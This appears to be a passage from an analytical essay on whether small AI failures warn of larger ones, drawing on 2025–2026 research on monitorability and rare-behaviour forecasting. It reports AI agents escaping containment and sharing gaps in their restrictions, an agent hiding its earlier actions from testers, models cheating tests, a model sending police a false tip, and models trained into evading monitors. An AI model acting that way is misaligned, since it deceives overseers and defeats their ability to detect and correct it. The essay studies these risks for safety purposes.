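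In a 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, Narayanan had explained why he expected continuity (Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). He thought progress would be gradual by default, partly because AI systems have to learn many tasks through real use. He also thought people could make it more gradual by how they structure research. For example, regular tests of how much AI helps a novice make a biological weapon would show the danger growing, so people would not go from complacency to sudden shock. His last reason was that policy would be in a very bad place without continuity, because the same form of argument used to demand preparations for a sudden jump could be used to demand costly preparations for aliens who might land tomorrow.

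The last reason is about the burden of proof and does not make gradual failure more likely. The second makes continuity depend partly on whether people choose to run tests, so the hypothesis could fail because nobody ran them. Narayanan accepted this, saying that if no early warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right kinds of measurement.

The summer's events show that clumsy failures can come before serious harm. They are weaker evidence that this usually happens, because an agent that hid its actions well would be missing from the record. Anthropic's search of its logs reduces this problem for one company, although its own model did most of the reading.

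The warnings also reached the public slowly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an article marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) point out that agents got loose inside OpenAI in May, but the company disclosed it only in late July, and the public learned in August how much worse it had been. An OpenAI team had noticed agents on the internet eight weeks before the disclosure. Small failures are useful warnings only if people can notice them, share them and fix the cause before a large failure. The eight-week delay did not matter much in 2026, but a similar delay might if agents were closer to being able to do serious harm.

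Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. In 2025 Narayanan thought cybersecurity was in "a pretty good place". He told Cotra that if he saw the advantage in cybersecurity shifting from defenders to attackers, he would accept that some level of AI capability was too dangerous to build without long preparation. Seventeen months later, he and Kapoor thought such a shift was plausible and called for urgent action. They recognised the possible shift before a disaster, which counts in favour of continuity. But their assessment of cybersecurity went from reassuring to urgent in less than a year and a half, which leaves little time to act on a warning.

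### Failures that people don't see

Kapoor and Narayanan attribute to the AI safety community the view that agents will learn to reason covertly, which would make alignment harder over time. A system that had its own aims, and understood that people would stop it if they found out, would have a reason to behave well until it expected to succeed. It would mostly avoid attempts that were likely to fail harmlessly, so its failures would have a high chance of progressing to harm and would produce few near misses, however good the reporting system was.

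AI systems may learn to hide their behaviour gradually, with clumsy first attempts that people can catch. People caught one such attempt when an agent edited its earlier activity during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test. But catching later attempts depends on people getting better at detection at least as fast as agents get better at hiding. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not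 kept pace with what agents can do.

A fall in recorded near misses would therefore be hard to interpret. AISI treats its counts of models cheating in tests as lower bounds, because the monitor it used may have missed some cases.

Near misses can also disappear without deception. Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (2026) that many of the most important AI failures look like ordinary work, spread across several systems and people, and weaken the checks that would have caught them. They are particularly worried about people relying on a system more than they should. Each satisfactory result makes people trust the system more, and severe errors may be too rare to correct that trust, so people may first notice their overreliance in a case with serious consequences.

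A hypothetical hospital uses an AI system to draft prescriptions, and the system makes 100 dangerous errors a year. At first, pharmacists check every draft and catch all 100 errors, so the hospital records 100 near misses. The drafts are nearly always right, and a few years later the pharmacists check only one in 20. They now catch about five errors a year, and about 95 reach patients. Recorded near misses have fallen by about 95%, which looks like an improvement, but patients are in much more danger.

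Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework but no new measurements, so it is unclear how common this problem is. The hospital could detect it fairly easily, though, by having someone thoroughly check a random sample of prescriptions every month, whatever the pharmacists thought of the system.

### New abilities and very large failures

A more capable model may also fail in ways that earlier models could not. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI, expects some abilities to arrive abruptly. Its article *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, in which computers went from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. If an ability arrives that quickly, people will have little time to study systems that have only a weak version of it.

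Go is a favourable example for this argument because a computer can play itself millions of times and the rules determine exactly who won. Narayanan thinks that many real tasks lack these advantages and that AI systems will have to learn them more slowly, from mistakes in real organisations. Cotra was less sure. She worried that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own research and put relatively little effort into products. The public would then see few of the intermediate systems, so a change that was gradual inside the company might look sudden from outside.

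The events of 2026 partly support her view. The agents were in training or tests, where outsiders could see very little, and the public learned about them largely because they had reached other people's systems. If the isolation had held, the same tendencies might have remained unknown outside the company for longer. The two sides largely agree that companies should be more transparent about how they use AI internally. Narayanan had told Cotra that he supported this, and described it as a way to achieve continuity.

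They differ more about whether anyone could learn from the first serious failure. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with roughly today's methods and understanding, which would leave nobody to investigate. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he shares the concern that the answers will come too late. Cotra hopes that harms will first appear in smaller forms, but thought in 2025 that the world might end up close to having only one chance.

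All of them can accept that small failures will come first. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the same break-ins as Kapoor and Narayanan, but see them as signs of worse to come. The main disagreement is whether a remedy that works on today's agents will also work on much more capable ones. A hundred near misses involving agents that cannot hide what they do might teach people a lot about restraining such agents, but very little about restraining agents that can.

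### Do the conditions for a forecast hold?

In mining, nuclear power and road traffic, forecasts based on small events work best when the system changes little, the events are fairly independent, and analysts know how often each barrier fails, but AI agents meet these conditions poorly.

Developers replace their models within months, and a new model may behave very differently. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5's rate of severe harm was about four times Opus 4.6's and 2.5 times Mythos 5.1's. A forecast based on Opus 4.6 would therefore have been too low for Mythos 5, and one based on Mythos 5 would have been too high for Mythos 5.1. A rare situation also may not occur often enough before the model is replaced to show how likely it is to cause harm. If it occurs ten times a month for three months and does no harm, the chance of harm each time could still be as high as one in ten.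 Developers can rerun such a situation many times, but they have to find it first.

Copies of a model also share its flaws. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same agent, and its developer thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that it will delete important files after a certain software update. If the copies failed independently, about ten would do so, and the first few companies affected could warn the rest. But copies of one model tend to behave alike. In the extreme case, there is a one in 1,000 chance that all 10,000 fail, and otherwise none do. The average is still ten failures, but if the update reaches every company on the same night, there will be no early failures to learn from.

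| | If the copies fail independently | If all copies share one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no failures | Less than 1 in 20,000 | 999 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 10,000 fail | Practically none | 1 in 1,000 |

If the developer released the update to a few companies first, failures there could give warning before the other companies received it, and whatever the developer learned from one copy would apply to all of them. This is one reason to introduce changes in stages even when every test has gone well.

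The barriers are also hard to assess. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood". An engineer who tests a safety valve 1,000 times learns roughly how often it will fail next year, because no opponent is looking for the valve's weak points. But an AI agent may look for a gap in its restrictions and tell other agents about it, as the agents at OpenAI did. A barrier's failure rate can also change with the information it receives. Anthropic's monitor flagged about 50 times as many of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's explanations, so an analyst could not have judged the monitor's reliability from either rate alone.

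### When training removes the warning

Developers usually respond to misbehaviour by training the model not to do it again. This can remove the cause, but it can also remove the visible behaviour and leave the cause in place. For example, after a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, Anthropic could have trained it never to submit forms on public websites. That would have prevented more false tips of that kind, but the model would still have been willing to invent a sighting, and might have done so later in an email or a report, where it could be harder to notice.

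Railroads had the same problem with people, since the threat of discipline led some crews to hide damaged switches instead of preventing the damage.

Developers will find it hard to tell from the results which effect the training has had. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that a round of training against their monitor has removed the cause and a 20% chance that it has only taught the model to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. Afterwards the monitor finds nothing, as it would in either case, so the chance of a hidden problem is still 20%. A second monitor that wasn't used in the training can help. If it would catch the hidden misbehaviour half the time and it also finds nothing, the chance of a hidden problem falls to about 11%. But the second monitor will become as uninformative as the first if the developers then train the model against it too.

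Some people extend this worry to control. In *The Warning Shot vs. Doom Balance Is Better for White-Box Control*, GabrielKS describes an argument that some fixes will not hold for later models, yet remove the harmless warnings that could alert society to greater dangers. Narayanan made a related point to Cotra, that when a measure prevents a problem completely until it fails, people then face the problem's strongest form with no practice on weaker ones.

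That is a reason to keep a control and record what it stops. A gateway that blocks and records an agent's attempt to log in turns a possible accident into a near miss. If the company studies and shares the record, people can learn from the attempt without anyone being harmed. A blocked attempt will attract much less public attention than a real break-in, so recording blocked attempts addresses the worry about learning better than the worry about alerting society.

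It is probably safest to find out why a model misbehaved before training it to stop, and to keep a copy of the original model for later tests. To test its explanation of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, Anthropic changed the second half of the model's training, which it could do only because it still had a version from the halfway point.

### A measured pyramid

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring an accident pyramid for AI. They wanted to forecast failures too rare to appear in a developer's tests. A test may use 1,000 queries, while people send a popular model billions.

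A language model can answer the same query differently each time. Suppose it refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 and answers it once. Jones and colleagues call that 1 in 1,000 chance of an answer the request's "elicitation probability". Each refusal is a kind of near miss, and the elicitation probability is its chance of progressing to a failure. Jones and colleagues could measure this chance for each query, whereas Heinrich could only estimate how often a slip ends in injury.

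In their main experiments, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to obtain instructions for making that substance. For every query, they calculated the probability that the model under test would give one particular harmful answer. They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and compared those forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

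Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log *Q*(*n*) is roughly *c*/*nᵏ*, so each tenfold increase in *n* shrinks it by the same proportion. To make the forecast, they fit the constants *c* and *k* to the ten riskiest queries in the small set. The method relies on extreme value theory, like the forecasts of road crashes from short gaps between cars.

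In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third, to 2.67, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of about 1 in 460. The last column shows the result if the second measurement is 1 in 10⁵ instead.

| Number of queries | Riskiest query | Riskiest query, if the second measurement is lower |
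|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 | 1 in 780 |

A tenfold difference in one measurement becomes a fifty-fold difference in the forecasts, so Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the small set.

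### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues compared their method, which concentrates on the riskiest queries in the small set, with a simpler one that fits a standard bell curve to the scores of all the queries in that set. The errors below are given as factors, so a forecast of 1 in 1,000 is wrong by a factor of ten if the true figure is 1 in 100.

| What they forecast | Typical error, their method | Typical error, simpler method |
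|---|---|---|
| Risk of the riskiest query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set level of risk | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 20 | 320 |
| Share of job descriptions that make the model favour a misaligned action | 11 | 13,000 |

Their method was clearly better, but some of its errors were still large. About 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the typical error, a factor of 50, covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of around 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. This bias is useful for safety because underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

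The chance of at least one harmful answer matters because small risks add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%.

The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment on misaligned actions. A language model wrote 100,000 descriptions of jobs and personalities for the model under test, such as a medical or sales assistant. The model under test then answered multiple-choice questions in which one answer would increase its power, keep it from being shut down or move its data elsewhere. The hardest questions were those on which no description in the small set had made the model favour the misaligned answer. On those questions, the forecast of the highest probability was wrong by 14 percentage points on average, only slightly better than the simpler method's 18. Jones and colleagues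 caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

The method cannot cover several of the failures that worry people most. It needs a clear test for the behaviour, so it cannot forecast behaviour that nobody has thought of or can recognise. It assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test, but attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and users find new uses for a model. If a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested, its scores and the forecast would both be low. The researchers never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the small set of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six.

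### Later work on rare behaviour

Measuring a very small probability by asking a model the same question repeatedly takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs far fewer. Researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe but otherwise similar version, collect its answers, and then correct for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, for example, each appearance counts as a thousandth of one. The researchers found that the resulting estimates for the original model can help predict risks after release. But someone still has to choose the queries and recognise a harmful answer.

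The choice of queries was a serious weakness. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested the forecasts of Jones and colleagues on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. The forecasts were of how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word, and they were too low for all eleven models. Because the models shared toxic prompts, this is weaker evidence than eleven unrelated failures would be, but it contrasts sharply with the earlier finding that only a third of forecasts were too low. The paper also shows mathematically that a forecast can be far too low whenever the test lacks a rare kind of input that users will later supply. Adding more queries of the familiar kinds does not solve this. Similarly, the company in the earlier example could not have learned from any number of slips how often a falling crane load kills someone.

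*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* proposes training a model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast from its milder ones. In a model with a deliberately planted weakness, and in a simple simulated world with rare traps, this made forecast errors about four to eight times smaller (14 to 60 times in squared error). It also reduced the worst risks at least about as much as training directly against them did. If the method works on larger systems, developers may not have to choose between making a model safer and keeping the milder failures that warn of worse ones. But the language models tested had at most eight billion parameters, presumably far fewer than the agents that broke into Hugging Face.
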